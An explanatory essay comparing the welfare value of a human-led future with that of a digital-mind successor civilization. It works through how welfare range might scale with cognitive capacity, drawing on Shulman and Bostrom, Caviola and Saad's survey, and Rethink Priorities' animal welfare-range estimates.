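# How Assumptions About Capacity and Intensity of Experience Change the Value of an AI Successor Civilization

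## What is being compared, and what goes into the sum

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. If such systems can exist, they might one day succeed humanity, meaning they would hold most resources and make most decisions. People who study the long-run future disagree about how good this successor civilization would be compared with a human-led future, in which humans, or those they choose, decide how to use resources. Some of the disagreement is about ethics and some about consciousness, but much of it depends on the narrower question of whether a mind that can think far more than a human can also feel far more.

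In one possible future, ten billion people are alive at any one time, each lives about a hundred years, and their civilization lasts a million years. That makes 10¹⁴ lives, the figure Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* for a humanity that stays on Earth and survives about as long as a typical mammal species. In a second future, the same number of digital minds live for the same length of experienced time, and each has a thousand times the cognitive capacity of a person. Both populations are equally content by their own standards. If extra capacity adds nothing to the strength of feeling, the two futures contain the same amount of welfare. If strength of feeling grows in proportion to capacity, the second contains a thousand times as much, and if it grows with the square of capacity, a million times as much.

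### Minds and what they can feel

Mogensen, Saad and Butlin write in *Digital Minds* that a system has subjective experience only if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a pain in the foot and nothing it is like to be in dreamless sleep. Some theories of consciousness imply that no computer could meet this condition, and the three philosophers disagree about how plausible those theories are. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others in early 2025. The median probability was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that one will ever exist. These figures are probably biased upward, since Caviola and Saad recruited largely from circles that already take the idea seriously.

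Capacity, written c, is a mind's cognitive or computational capacity on a scale where a typical human is 1. A mind's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel per unit of time, on a scale where the human range is 1. The concept comes from work on animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wanted to compare help for chickens or fish with help for people, and in its *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, Bob Fischer likens welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the human range is 100 points wide and the chicken's is 10, running from −5 to 5. A caged hen who is half as badly off as a hen can be is at −2.5. If she moves to an aviary where she is only a quarter as badly off as she can be, she rises to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 points, or 1.25% of the human range. On Fischer's assumptions,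 a point of welfare counts the same for a hen as for a person, but the hen has less at stake because her range is narrower.

Applying this to machines takes some care because Fischer sets the top of the human range at the average welfare of an average person in full health. That benchmark suits comparisons with medical spending but has no equivalent for a machine nobody has built. At least one of Caviola and Saad's respondents had the same worry about people, noting that we may have no clear idea of the outer limits of human happiness and suffering.

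Intensity is how strongly good or bad an experience feels per unit of subjective time, whereas richness is how much the experience contains. A conductor may hear forty instruments where a novice hears a blur of sound, yet enjoy the concert no more than the novice does. Subjective speed is how much time a mind experiences per clock hour, so a fast mind can accumulate a great deal of pleasure without any moment of it being intense. However, the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda in philosophy, leaves open whether felt intensity is a single dimension and how, if at all, cognitive and emotional complexity relate to the range of intensities a being can feel.

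### Five factors

The total view holds that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. Greaves and MacAskill adopt it as a working assumption before trying their argument on rival views, and it gives the comparison a simple form:

**total welfare = number of minds × subjective time each lives × welfare range × average share of that range realized × probability that they feel anything**

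The share runs from −1, for a life spent entirely at the worst the mind can feel, through 0 at neutral, to 1 at the best. (If a range is symmetrical about neutral, its best point lies only half a range above zero, so the product comes out twice too large. The error is the same for every kind of mind and cancels in any ratio.)

Suppose people in the human future above realize an average share of 0.3. The human total is then 10¹⁴ lives × 100 years × 1 × 0.3 × 1, or 3 × 10¹⁵. If the successors have the same number of lives, lifespan and share, but a welfare range of 1,000 and a probability of one half that they feel anything, their total is 1.5 × 10¹⁸, or 500 times the human total. With a welfare range of 1, their total would be half the human total, and with a range of one million, it would be 500,000 times the human total.

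The factors differ greatly in how far they can move this result. The share and the probability both have a maximum of 1. Halving the probability halves the answer, and only a probability below one in a thousand would cancel a thousandfold range. The share's sign matters more than its size. At −0.3, the successor civilization becomes five hundred times as bad as the human one is good, and a wider range makes the outcome worse. Caviola and Saad also asked whether the balance would be positive or negative for all digital minds existing ten years after the first. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the median answer was 5, mildly positive, but a fifth of those who answered expected a negative balance. Optimists pointed out that designers could build minds to be happy, while pessimists pointed out that designers might optimize for usefulness without considering happiness.

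The number of minds, the time they live and the welfare range have no such obvious limits. The sum measures time as experienced time, which Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the right measure of how much a longer life is worth to a fast mind. Other writers include speed in a mind's "welfare capacity". By their definition, a machine that had feelings of ordinary human strength but ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would have a thousand times human welfare capacity. Here, its welfare range would still be 1, and the factor of a thousand would count as time. Counting it twice would overstate the machine's welfare a thousandfold.

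The last factor is the probability that the successors are digital minds, which have experiences by definition, rather than capable machines with no inner life. If the doubt is about whether any computer can be conscious, a probability of one half means an even chance of the full total or zero, not a civilization in which half the machines feel something. The factors are also not independent. A theory of consciousness that determines whether machines feel may also determine how much they feel, and in that case multiplying an average probability by an average range can give the wrong expected total.

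### How the welfare range might grow with capacity

The simplest way to state an assumption about capacity and feeling is a power law: welfare range equals c to the power a. The number a is the scaling exponent. At a = 0 the range is flat, at a = 1 it grows in proportion to capacity, and above 1 it grows more steeply than that. A fourth possibility is a curve that rises and then levels off at a ceiling. Here is the welfare range each assumption gives to minds of three sizes:

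| Assumption | c = 10 | c = 1,000 | c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slower than proportional (a = 0.5) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Proportional (a = 1) | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steeper than proportional (a = 2) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| Ceiling at 10 times the human range | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

The last row uses the formula Mc / (c + M − 1), where M is the ceiling. Many other curves have the right shape.

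Each row corresponds to an account of where feeling comes from. *On Moral Scaling Laws*, an online essay, describes several such accounts without endorsing any. Proportional growth follows if a mind's feelings come from many small parts working more or less independently, such as minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons in the cortex. If feeling instead comes from interactions between parts of two different kinds, a mind with a thousand times as many of each kind has a million times as many possible pairings, which gives a = 2. But many of those pairings may never influence anything, in which case the exponent is lower, possibly below 1.

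The essay also gives an argument for exponential growth with brain size, which is faster than any power law. If an animal would still be conscious after losing any random 3% of its minicolumns, perhaps each possible remaining 97% already counts as a separate subject, and the number of these subjects grows exponentially with brain size. The essay concedes that the argument fails if the average weight of each overlapping subject shrinks as fast as their number grows.

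These accounts all relate a mind's size or complexity to its moral worth, which is not quite the sense of capacity needed here. A better algorithm could make a machine a thousand times as capable without adding any parts, and under the argument for proportional growth, its range would then be no wider than before.

Intensity may have a ceiling, because a feeling that already takes up a mind's whole attention may have no room to get stronger. Shulman and Bostrom raise this possibility but doubt it. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents also suspected that the nature of welfare allows only a narrow range of variation. The comparison depends on how high the ceiling is. If it is 10, a mind of capacity 1,000 has almost the same range as a mind of capacity 1,000,000. If it is 10,000, the mind of capacity 1,000 has a range of about 909, close to the 1,000 that strict proportionality would give.

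### One mind or one budget

So far both futures have had the same number of minds. A real civilization would have a stock of energy and hardware, and would have to decide what sort of minds to run on it. More capable minds presumably need more resources. Let the resources needed to run a mind grow as c to the power b, where b is the cost exponent. As c rises, a fixed stock then supports fewer minds, each with a wider range. If nothing else changes, the welfare the stock can yield varies as c to the power a − b.

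One highly capable mind can therefore feel more than a human-scale mind but produce less welfare than many human-scale minds running on the same resources. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a mind of capacity 1,000 has about 32 times the human range, but the same hardware could run a thousand human-scale digital minds.

Writers often confuse how efficiently a being turns resources into welfare with how much welfare it can have, and the term "super-beneficiary" adds to the confusion because it has been defined both ways. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Caviola and Saad use the term for an individual whose capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's, and their survey set the threshold at a thousand times human capacity. A small, contented program that uses few resources could meet Shulman and Bostrom's definition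 but fall far short of Caviola and Saad's. An enormous machine with two thousand times a human's welfare capacity that used a million times the resources would meet only Caviola and Saad's.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds above the thousandfold line ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. The mean was much higher, at 23.1%, because a minority expected these minds to account for a large share. Some respondents doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, which bears directly on the scaling exponent. Others thought ten years was too short to build such minds, or saw no commercial reason to try, but those doubts have little bearing on a civilization that lasts a million years.

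### Why longtermists care

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Its advocates often begin by estimating how many lives the future could hold, and in those estimates digital minds far outnumber biological ones. Greaves and MacAskill give 10¹⁴ future lives for an Earthbound civilization without digital life and 10¹⁸ with it. For a civilization spread across the Milky Way, they give 10³⁶ without digital life and 10⁴⁵ with it. A one-in-a-billion chance of the digital Milky Way civilization therefore contributes as many expected lives as the certainty of the biological one.

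The estimates behind these figures come from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), which counts in "human-life-equivalents". Counting digital lives in that unit requires an exchange rate between a digital life and a human one, and on the total view that rate depends partly on welfare range. If every mind in the digital Milky Way had a thousand times the human range, and lived as long and as well by its own standards as a person does, the 10⁴⁵ lives would contain as much welfare as 10⁴⁸ human ones.

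*Digital minds are most of what matters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that all other welfare is a "rounding error" compared with that of digital minds. Its first two reasons are that digital minds need few resources to run and that space has a lot of available energy, and its third is the intensity of their experience. The first two would be enough to support that conclusion, if one accepts the population estimates and is willing to multiply very large numbers by small probabilities. Intensity matters more when both futures contain similar numbers of digital minds. A human-led civilization could also fill the galaxy with digital minds, and then the number of minds would no longer determine which future is better.

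The assumption also affects what longtermists should try to prevent. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* points out that, on views that place most future moral weight in digital minds, the importance of reducing existential risk depends partly on ensuring that those minds exist and have good lives. If their lives would be bad, a wide welfare range makes their survival worse by the same factor that would make it better if their lives were good.

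## The view that more capable minds can feel far more

Most of the case for digital minds that feel far more than people do starts from the fact that natural selection shaped human pleasure and pain to produce offspring, not happiness. Shulman and Bostrom divide the case into hedonic skew, which concerns how much time a mind spends in the better parts of the human scale of pleasure and pain, and hedonic range, which concerns whether a mind could feel pleasure or pain beyond the ends of that scale.

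### Skew and range

People enjoy food only while they are hungry, and sexual pleasure depends on libido. The pleasure of outranking others is scarce because not everyone can outrank everyone else. Boredom and tolerance reduce much of the remaining pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could loosen these limits in a digital mind, which could then sustain intense pleasure without the painful parts of human life. They expect advanced technology to improve the balance for humans too, but with greater drawbacks. Humans might need brain surgery or heavy drug use, and a person who changed radically enough might lose their identity, a risk that a newly built mind doesn't face because it has no earlier self.

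In the five-factor sum, skew changes the average share of its range that a mind realizes. That share cannot exceed 1, so if people average 0.3, even a population always at the top of the same range would do only a little over three times as well. Doing thousands of times as well would require a wider range.

Shulman and Bostrom call the possibility of a wider range more speculative. They argue from how quickly an animal can lose or gain chances to reproduce. Someone who stays in a fire for a few moments may lose any chance of having more children. Eating and mating affect reproduction less per second, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few expected offspring. If the strength of a feeling corresponds to the strength of the behavior it prompts, selection would tend to make the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. Designers could avoid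 that imbalance by building a mind whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human torments.

How much this adds depends on how unequal human pain and pleasure are in intensity. Suppose the worst human pain is 20 times as intense as the best human pleasure. On a scale where the whole human range is 1, the best pleasure is about 0.05 above neutral and the worst pain about 0.95 below it. A mind that could go 0.95 in both directions would have a range of 1.9. Its best moments would be about 20 times as good as a human's best, but its range would be less than twice a human's, and this would be true whatever the ratio of human pain to pleasure. The five-factor sum misses most of this gain because it puts neutral at the same point in every mind's range.

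So the argument allows for happy lives much better than human ones, but only by as many times as human pain exceeds human pleasure. A thousandfold gain would require pain to be a thousand times stronger than pleasure. The argument also doesn't depend on capacity, since a digital mind no cleverer than a person could have the same pleasures.

The link between stakes and intensity is also open to doubt. A pain has to outweigh an animal's other motives to make it drop everything and run, but if those motives are mild, a moderate pain is enough. High stakes would then explain why pain from a burn takes priority over the pleasure of a meal, but not why it should be 20 times as strong. Intense feeling may also have biological drawbacks. Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat the capacity for feeling as a product of evolutionary trade-offs, which may include limits from energy, brain architecture and development.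 If such constraints made human feelings less intense, a machine without them might feel more intensely than we do, but nobody knows how much more.

### When a feeling already fills the mind

Shulman and Bostrom add that bliss or misery more completely outside human experience might also be possible. One objection is that a feeling can't get any stronger once it fills a mind's whole attention. They reply in a footnote that a larger, "more conscious" mind could plausibly contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience.

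According to this reply, the amount of experience can keep growing even if intensity stops at the ceiling. The reply succeeds only if one mind's pain can be greater in amount than another's equally intense pain, and if the extra amount counts toward welfare.

Years earlier, Bostrom (2006) had worked out one sense of "amount" in *Quantity of experience*. He asks whether copying a brain in severe pain results in two pains or a single pain that both brains produce, and argues that there are two. If there were only one, copying a tortured brain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on that ground. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so on the single-pain view nobody could ever cause new pain.

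Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious program, and an engineer who splits every wire and component lengthwise by sliding in a sheet of insulation until there are two separate computers. If the insulation is leaky, or if a computer with unreliable parts runs the program correctly by luck, he thinks the number of experiences can be a fraction, so a machine might have 0.85 of a mind. A subject whose pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3 in this way would not notice, because the pain would feel just as bad. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. He considers calling this dimension "intensity" but warns that the word could mislead.

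Bostrom's account makes the footnote's idea of a greater amount of experience intelligible, but it gives little support to the claim that bigger minds have more experience. In his cases, one reliable run of a program produces one mind's worth of experience, and producing more requires more independent runs. If an engineer doubles every logic gate in a machine but joins each pair's outputs back together, the machine has twice the hardware but still has one experience. On this account, a large mind would hold a thousand units of pain only if it contained a thousand processes that could each support the pain alone, and it would then be hard to tell from a thousand smaller minds. The experiences of animals, infants and people falling asleep differ in quality, but Bostrom does not think it obvious that they also differ in quantity. The same caution applies to a mind much more capable than a human's.

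"More conscious" could instead refer to breadth of experience. Sunburn across the whole back is worse than sunburn on one shoulder, even if no patch of skin hurts more. If a larger mind can feel more at once, a pain that fills it could be worse than an equally intense pain that fills a small one. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list "scope of awareness" separately from the strength of pleasures and pains, and contrast an alert human with a drowsy mouse. They give no rule for converting scope into welfare. The Global Priorities Institute treats whether equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are as an open question.

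The alternative is to measure a feeling by the fraction of a mind it occupies. Brian Tomasik, in *Is brain size morally relevant*, compares a person who stubs a toe with a fruit fly that dies of an electric shock. More neurons may respond in the person, but the toe matters little to them, while the shock overwhelms everything else in the fly. The reply to the ceiling objection succeeds if amounts add up but fails if fractions count, because no mind can be more than fully occupied, whatever its size. Shulman and Bostrom say only that adding up amounts is plausible, so their footnote can't establish a large welfare range without a further argument for that assumption.

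### Minds within a mind

A large brain might also hold more experience because it contains more than one subject. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules set out an argument for this before rejecting it. Its premises are that some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone, and that any such group is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system. Together they imply that a human brain contains conscious subjects besides the one that speaks.

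The second premise draws on a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. A billion people in China use two-way radios to act as neurons, together reproducing the workings of one human mind for an hour. Block thought it absurd that this system would be conscious and used it as an objection to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play in a larger system. Some philosophers accept that the system would be conscious. If they are right, a conscious mind can have conscious parts, because the people holding the radios would stay conscious while taking part.

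The possible numbers are large enough to matter even to someone who finds all this unlikely. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 8.6 million groups of 10,000, and some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Fischer and colleagues assign a 5% chance to each premise, and also to the possibility that the whole brain divides into conscious groups of 10,000 neurons. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is then about 1,076. If each of these chances is 20% instead, the expected number is 68,801. A machine with a thousand times as many parts might have a thousand times as many subjects, and Fischer and colleagues note that a digital mind could well have more subjects than a human does.

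They nevertheless give the premises very low credence. Many theories of consciousness identify only the brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience, and a cluster of neurons that cannot report anything falls outside that evidence. Functionalism does not help much, because it requires a state to have the right relations to inputs, behavior and other states, and having enough neurons does not guarantee them. A fruit fly's 200,000 neurons evolved to run a whole fly, whereas any 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to do a small part of running a human. A participant in the online discussion *Why might one value animals far less than humans* makes a similar point about larger pieces. One percent of a human brain has at least about as many neurons as a magpie's brain, but it is doubtful that anyone could cut out a piece that size as conscious as a magpie.

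Carl Shulman is more sympathetic to the idea of hidden minds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016), he suggests that people naturally discount processes they cannot observe in themselves, such as those in the gut's nervous system or the brain's non-dominant hemisphere, though on reflection he does not endorse the discount. But even if such processes feel something, their feelings need not match those of the mind they belong to. An AI successor could sincerely report being happy while containing millions of subjects whose welfare it knew nothing about. Fischer and colleagues point out that if nobody can tell how an action affects such subsystems, the expected effects on their welfare cancel out.

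### From insects to people to machines

Many people believe that a human can suffer and enjoy more than a bee can. If this is because humans have richer minds, then a mind as far beyond a human's as a human's is beyond a bee's should be able to feel even more.

Shulman gives a detailed version of this argument in *Why might one value animals far less than humans*, starting with a count of components. A human has on the order of 10,000 times as many photoreceptors as a honeybee, and the gap widens at later stages of visual processing. If each detection of an edge or a color adds a little experience, the human total is far greater. The same may be true of pleasure and pain, since each reward or punishment changes many more connections and dispositions in a larger brain.

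He then considers minds above the human level by imagining a billion people whose brains are linked by neural interfaces. They exchange memories, sensations and instructions, and as the bandwidth rises they begin to behave like a single organism. Shulman asks whether, near the end of this process, their total experience would have shrunk to that of one to ten people. He guesses that the combined mind would have at least the same order of consciousness and moral weight as the separate people had together.

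This is the best argument in the case for very large minds, because it starts with beings who certainly feel and has no step at which most of the feeling obviously disappears. It shows less about intensity. If the combined mind is a billion people large and has a billion people's worth of experience, the scaling exponent is 1, and joining the people has added no welfare. The argument also would not apply to a machine that was more capable because of better algorithms. Another participant suggests that the total might even fall if the network reorganized itself, because linked brains would duplicate one another's work and each could do less of it.

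Extrapolating from animals to machines also depends on the shape of the curve. Proportional growth and the curve that levels off at ten times the human range are almost identical below human capacity. At a tenth of human capacity, the first gives a range of 0.10 and the second 0.11. At a hundredth, they give 0.010 and 0.011. Nobody could detect a difference that small in animals, and Rethink Priorities (2020) found no good objective measure yet of how intensely animals feel. But at a million times human capacity the two curves differ by a factor of 100,000, so a curve that fit every animal closely could still be very wrong about machines.

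Intensity of feeling may not rise steadily with cognitive capacity even below the human level. Rethink Priorities concluded that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity, and that some aspects of cognitive sophistication go with a wider range and others with a narrower one. A rat has at most about 1% of a human's neurons. If rats can feel nearly as intensely as people, the hundredfold increase in neurons from rats to humans made little difference, and whatever lets humans feel more intensely than insects appeared in brains much smaller than ours.

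The comparison with insects does give a reason not to treat humans as the natural limit. It would be a strange coincidence if the strongest possible feelings occurred in the first species able to write about them. Shulman and Bostrom are similarly suspicious of the idea that human-sized minds are the most efficient. But a limit at twice the human range would avoid the coincidence as well as a limit at a million times that range.

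### Intensity by design and intensity by default

Minds with very intense feelings could be built deliberately, or they could result automatically from building very capable minds. The scaling exponent describes only the automatic growth. If an engineer gave a mind of ordinary human capacity a hundred times the human range of feeling, that would prove that intense digital minds are possible, but it would not be evidence about the exponent.

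Shulman and Bostrom's arguments about skew and evolution concern what a designer could do, as does a suggestion in the comments on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay expresses doubt that the maximum intensity of pleasure can differ between minds. A commenter replies that someone could copy a human brain digitally and make a series of changes meant to strengthen its feelings, for instance by adjusting the neurons that cause or dampen pain. These changes need not make the brain any better at mathematics. Because each version would differ only slightly from the last, it might be possible to tell that the feelings were getting stronger.

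The larger "more conscious" mind, the conscious subsystems and the billion linked people are different because they could give a mind more welfare capacity without anyone intending it. But all three do so by increasing the amount of experience, and the first two depend on premises that have little evidence. Bostrom and Shulman propose that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. That would make computation necessary for rich experience but not sufficient, so a machine could do an enormous amount of computation and feel very little. Greater capacity might also raise the highest intensity a designer could reach, while leaving most capable minds far below it.

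If intense feeling has to be designed, a successor civilization's welfare depends heavily on why its members were built. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which firms keep producing digital minds until the minds' wages barely cover their running costs, and replace each mind as soon as a newer one could earn more on the same hardware. Under that pressure, a firm would pay for intense pleasure only if it made a mind work better. It might do the opposite, since the Forum essay points out that a mind that never tired of a pleasure could get stuck repeating it.

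The philosopher David Pearce proposes a possible way around this, which he calls "gradients of bliss". A mind designed this way would always feel good, and the difference between good and better would motivate it. Shulman and Bostrom mention the idea as a proposal for biological minds, but it could apply to digital workers too. However, if small differences are enough to motivate a worker, its employer has no reason to give it a wide range of feeling. Small differences around neutral, or well below it, might work just as well.

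An AI's pain could become intense without anyone intending it. An animal in prolonged agony eats less, breeds less and is more likely to fall ill, so natural selection works against agony that serves no purpose. A developer, however, can easily multiply a penalty in a training program by a thousand. Nobody knows whether a larger penalty would cause a stronger feeling, but if it did, an indifferent developer might make a mind able to feel more pain but no more pleasure. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be practicable to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. They also want to regulate who can create minds, because firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents normally have for their children.

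Suppose that successors have a thousand times human capacity, and that a welfare range of 1,000 is possible for them but takes deliberate design. If nobody designs for it, their range stays at 1 and their extra capacity adds no welfare. If their builders give one mind in a hundred the wider range and let it realize a share of 0.9, while the others realize the 0.3 assumed for people, the total is about 31 times that of an equal number of people who live equally long, and that 1% of minds has 97% of it. If intensity instead grows automatically in proportion to capacity, every successor has the wider range, whether its life is good or bad, and the successors' advantage comes from their capability. If the intensity has to be designed, people who wanted such minds to exist could build them without giving up control of the future.

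## The view that intensity grows slowly, not at all, or falls

The main reason to doubt that more capable minds feel more strongly is based on what feelings do for an animal. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* describes three functions that biologists attribute to pleasure and pain: telling the animal what is good or bad for it, helping it learn, and letting it weigh needs as different as food and safety on a common scale. Alonso and Schuck-Paim cite an experiment in which hermit crabs that received electric shocks gave up a preferred shell only when the shock was bad enough to outweigh the value of the shelter.

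### Feelings as a ranking

To choose well, a crab needs its pain to outweigh its attachment to its shell when a shock is dangerous, but not when the shock is trivial. If everything the crab felt became twice as strong, it would make the same choices. A mind with a thousand times human capacity would have more options to compare and could foresee more of their consequences, but its most urgent feeling would still only need to outweigh the next most urgent one. The extra capacity would go into finer distinctions and better plans. On this view, intensity doesn't grow with capacity, so the scaling exponent is 0.

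Shriver makes a similar argument about brains in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Any behavior that pain produces has a maximum, and a nervous system can reach that maximum with few active neurons or many, depending on how they are connected. There is therefore no evolutionary pressure for pain to keep increasing as brains get bigger.

Finer distinctions might still stretch the scale. Shriver describes two accounts from the philosopher Henry Shevlin of what happens when a mind gets better at telling good from bad. On the compression account, the new gradations fit between the old extremes, like tenths of a degree marked on a thermometer. On the expansion account, they push the extremes further apart. Expansion would follow if there were a smallest difference that any mind could feel, since a mind could then add steps only by lengthening its scale. Nobody knows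 whether there is such a minimum, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer either account.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak goes further, arguing that a beetle's experiences may matter as much as a human's. In Shriver's summary, she holds that feeling good or bad represents how well an animal's situation serves its survival and reproduction, compared with its alternatives. A beetle always has a best available option, just as a person does, so the best feeling represents the same thing for both. But her conclusion also requires that these states not feel dramatically different to beetles and people, which is the point in dispute.

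The same gap weakens the whole functional argument. A participant in the online discussion *Might intense agony be widespread* asks whether experiences could have an intensity close to zero and still lead to the same behavior. If only relative strength matters for behavior, they could, and they could also be a thousand times stronger than ours. In the comments on Alonso and Schuck-Paim's essay, a reader imagines two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, that both put food first when they are starving, although Dolores feels severe pain and Mildred feels mild pain. If the severe pain does Dolores no harm, natural selection would not remove it. Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept that this could happen, although they expect very intense feelings to be harmful in most cases. The functional argument therefore gives no reason to expect intensity to rise with capability, but it doesn't rule out that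 the range of intensity varies widely between minds for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

Rethink Priorities tries to narrow the possibilities by connecting motivation to absolute intensity. It would be strange for someone to feel extreme pain without wanting to escape it, or to be desperate to avoid a mild pain. If that connection holds for other animals, feelings too faint to notice would be useless to an insect, and an insect whose feelings were all overwhelming couldn't make decisions. Evolved minds of very different sizes would then all need some feelings of moderate strength. This would rule out an animal that feels only very faint pleasure and pain, but the strongest human feelings could still be many times stronger than an insect's strongest feelings.

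### What the animal estimates suggest

Between 2021 and 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities led by Bob Fischer tried to estimate how much welfare ranges differ between animal species. The team had no direct measure of intensity, so it looked for traits connected with the functions of feelings. For example, if pain helps an animal learn, then the ability to unlearn a response that is no longer rewarded is weak evidence about the animal's capacity for pain. Other traits included memory, boredom, mourning and a response to painkillers. The team reviewed the scientific literature on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species.

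*Moral Weight Explainer*, a guide to the project, describes how the team turned this evidence into numbers. For each species and trait, they chose a range of probabilities that the species has the trait. "Lean yes", for instance, meant 50% to 75%. They counted a trait as absent if nobody had studied it in that species. They then ran thousands of simulations, each of which randomly assigned traits to the species using probabilities from those ranges. Humans had every trait in every simulation.

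The team used nine models to convert traits into a welfare range and gave each model the same weight. One model counted all traits equally and another left out social traits. Some cubed the score, so that a species with half the traits got an eighth of the human range instead of half. Others gave more weight to traits related to pleasure and pain, and one used only the number of neurons. The team also built an "Equality Model" but left it out because critics could call it biased toward animals. The researchers then adjusted the results for the probability that each species feels anything and for how fast it might experience time, discounting the second adjustment for doubt.

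These are the medians that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, with the human range set at 1:

| Animal | Estimated range | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

The estimate for shrimp, 0.031, is low largely because the team put the probability that shrimp feel anything at only about 31%. Without that adjustment, it would be roughly 0.1. Using 0.031 as the welfare range in the five-factor calculation and then multiplying by the probability of feeling would adjust for that probability twice.

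The estimates have also changed. The project's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, gives mean estimates of about 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The shrimp estimate is almost nine times the earlier median, though Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method didn't change. He still stands by the project's main finding, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. Rethink Priorities calls the individual numbers placeholders and puts more trust in broader claims, such as a 65% probability that, if the vertebrates it studied feel anything, their ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range.

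A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken but, on the 2023 estimate, three times its welfare range. If welfare range kept rising that slowly above the human level, a mind a thousand times as large as ours would have less than four times our range. Proportional growth would give it a thousand times our range.

The slow rise comes partly from the way the team scored the animals. A species with a third of the traits gets about a third of the human range if the model counts traits equally, but one twenty-seventh if it cubes the score. The team had no evidence showing which method was right. It also recorded traits as present or absent, so an animal that can barely manage a task gets the same credit as one that does it easily. If the strongest feelings depend on how well developed a trait is, this scoring would make the species look too similar. Counting unstudied traits as absent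 makes them look too different.

Fischer's team defends the small differences by saying it assumed no difference that it couldn't justify from the literature. It also assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, so human advantages such as language count only if they affect how intensely people feel. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that replacing hedonism with another theory would probably change the differences between species by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold change would still be large compared with the gap between a chicken and a human in the table.

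### Counting neurons

Weighting animals by neuron count gives a much steeper curve. William MacAskill uses this count as a rough guide in *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022), he calculates that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one. The same method gives wild fish together 17 times the weight of humans.

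These comparisons depend heavily on the method used. About 25 billion chickens are alive at any time. If each counts for 0.332 of a person, as the 2023 estimate has it, together they have as much capacity for welfare at any moment as about 8 billion people, roughly everyone on Earth. If each instead counts for one 390th of a person, they have only as much as 64 million people.

Neurons have some practical advantages as a measure. Scientists can count them, and the counts mostly match how people already rank animals, with humans ahead of chimpanzees, then dogs, chickens and flies. Shriver grants that every capacity relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. He also thinks that weighting animals by neuron count is better than giving them no weight, as economists usually do.

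He mainly objects that neuron count is a poor measure of anything that might matter. A brain's processing power also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are and how fast they fire. Bees have tiny brains, but Rethink Priorities notes that they play and can use one sense to recognize an object they know through another. Processing power may not determine strength of feeling either. Few people would say that a child's pain matters less because the child would do badly on an intelligence test.

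Brain research offers little support for the idea that more neurons mean more pain. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in certain areas, but people with chronic pain often have less brain tissue in areas linked to pain. Shriver also describes a 2013 experiment in which Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain. It was right more than 90% of the time, but it relied on decreases in activity as well as increases, so the pattern of activity seemed to matter more than the amount.

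Shriver also imagines an engineer who takes a small network of neurons and replaces one direct connection with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always sets off the next. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before. It seems implausible that it could feel 62.5% more. A defender of neuron counts can reply that real brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, so the ones that remain probably do useful work. That reply is reasonable for animals but less convincing for software, which can waste a huge amount of computing power if it is badly written and someone keeps paying to run it.

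Elephants pose a different problem for neuron counts. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, so a simple count would give it three times our welfare range. But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that elephants may need such a large cerebellum partly to control the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle. The elephant's cerebral cortex has 5.6 billion neurons and a human's has 16.3 billion, so counting only cortical neurons would give the elephant about a third of our range.

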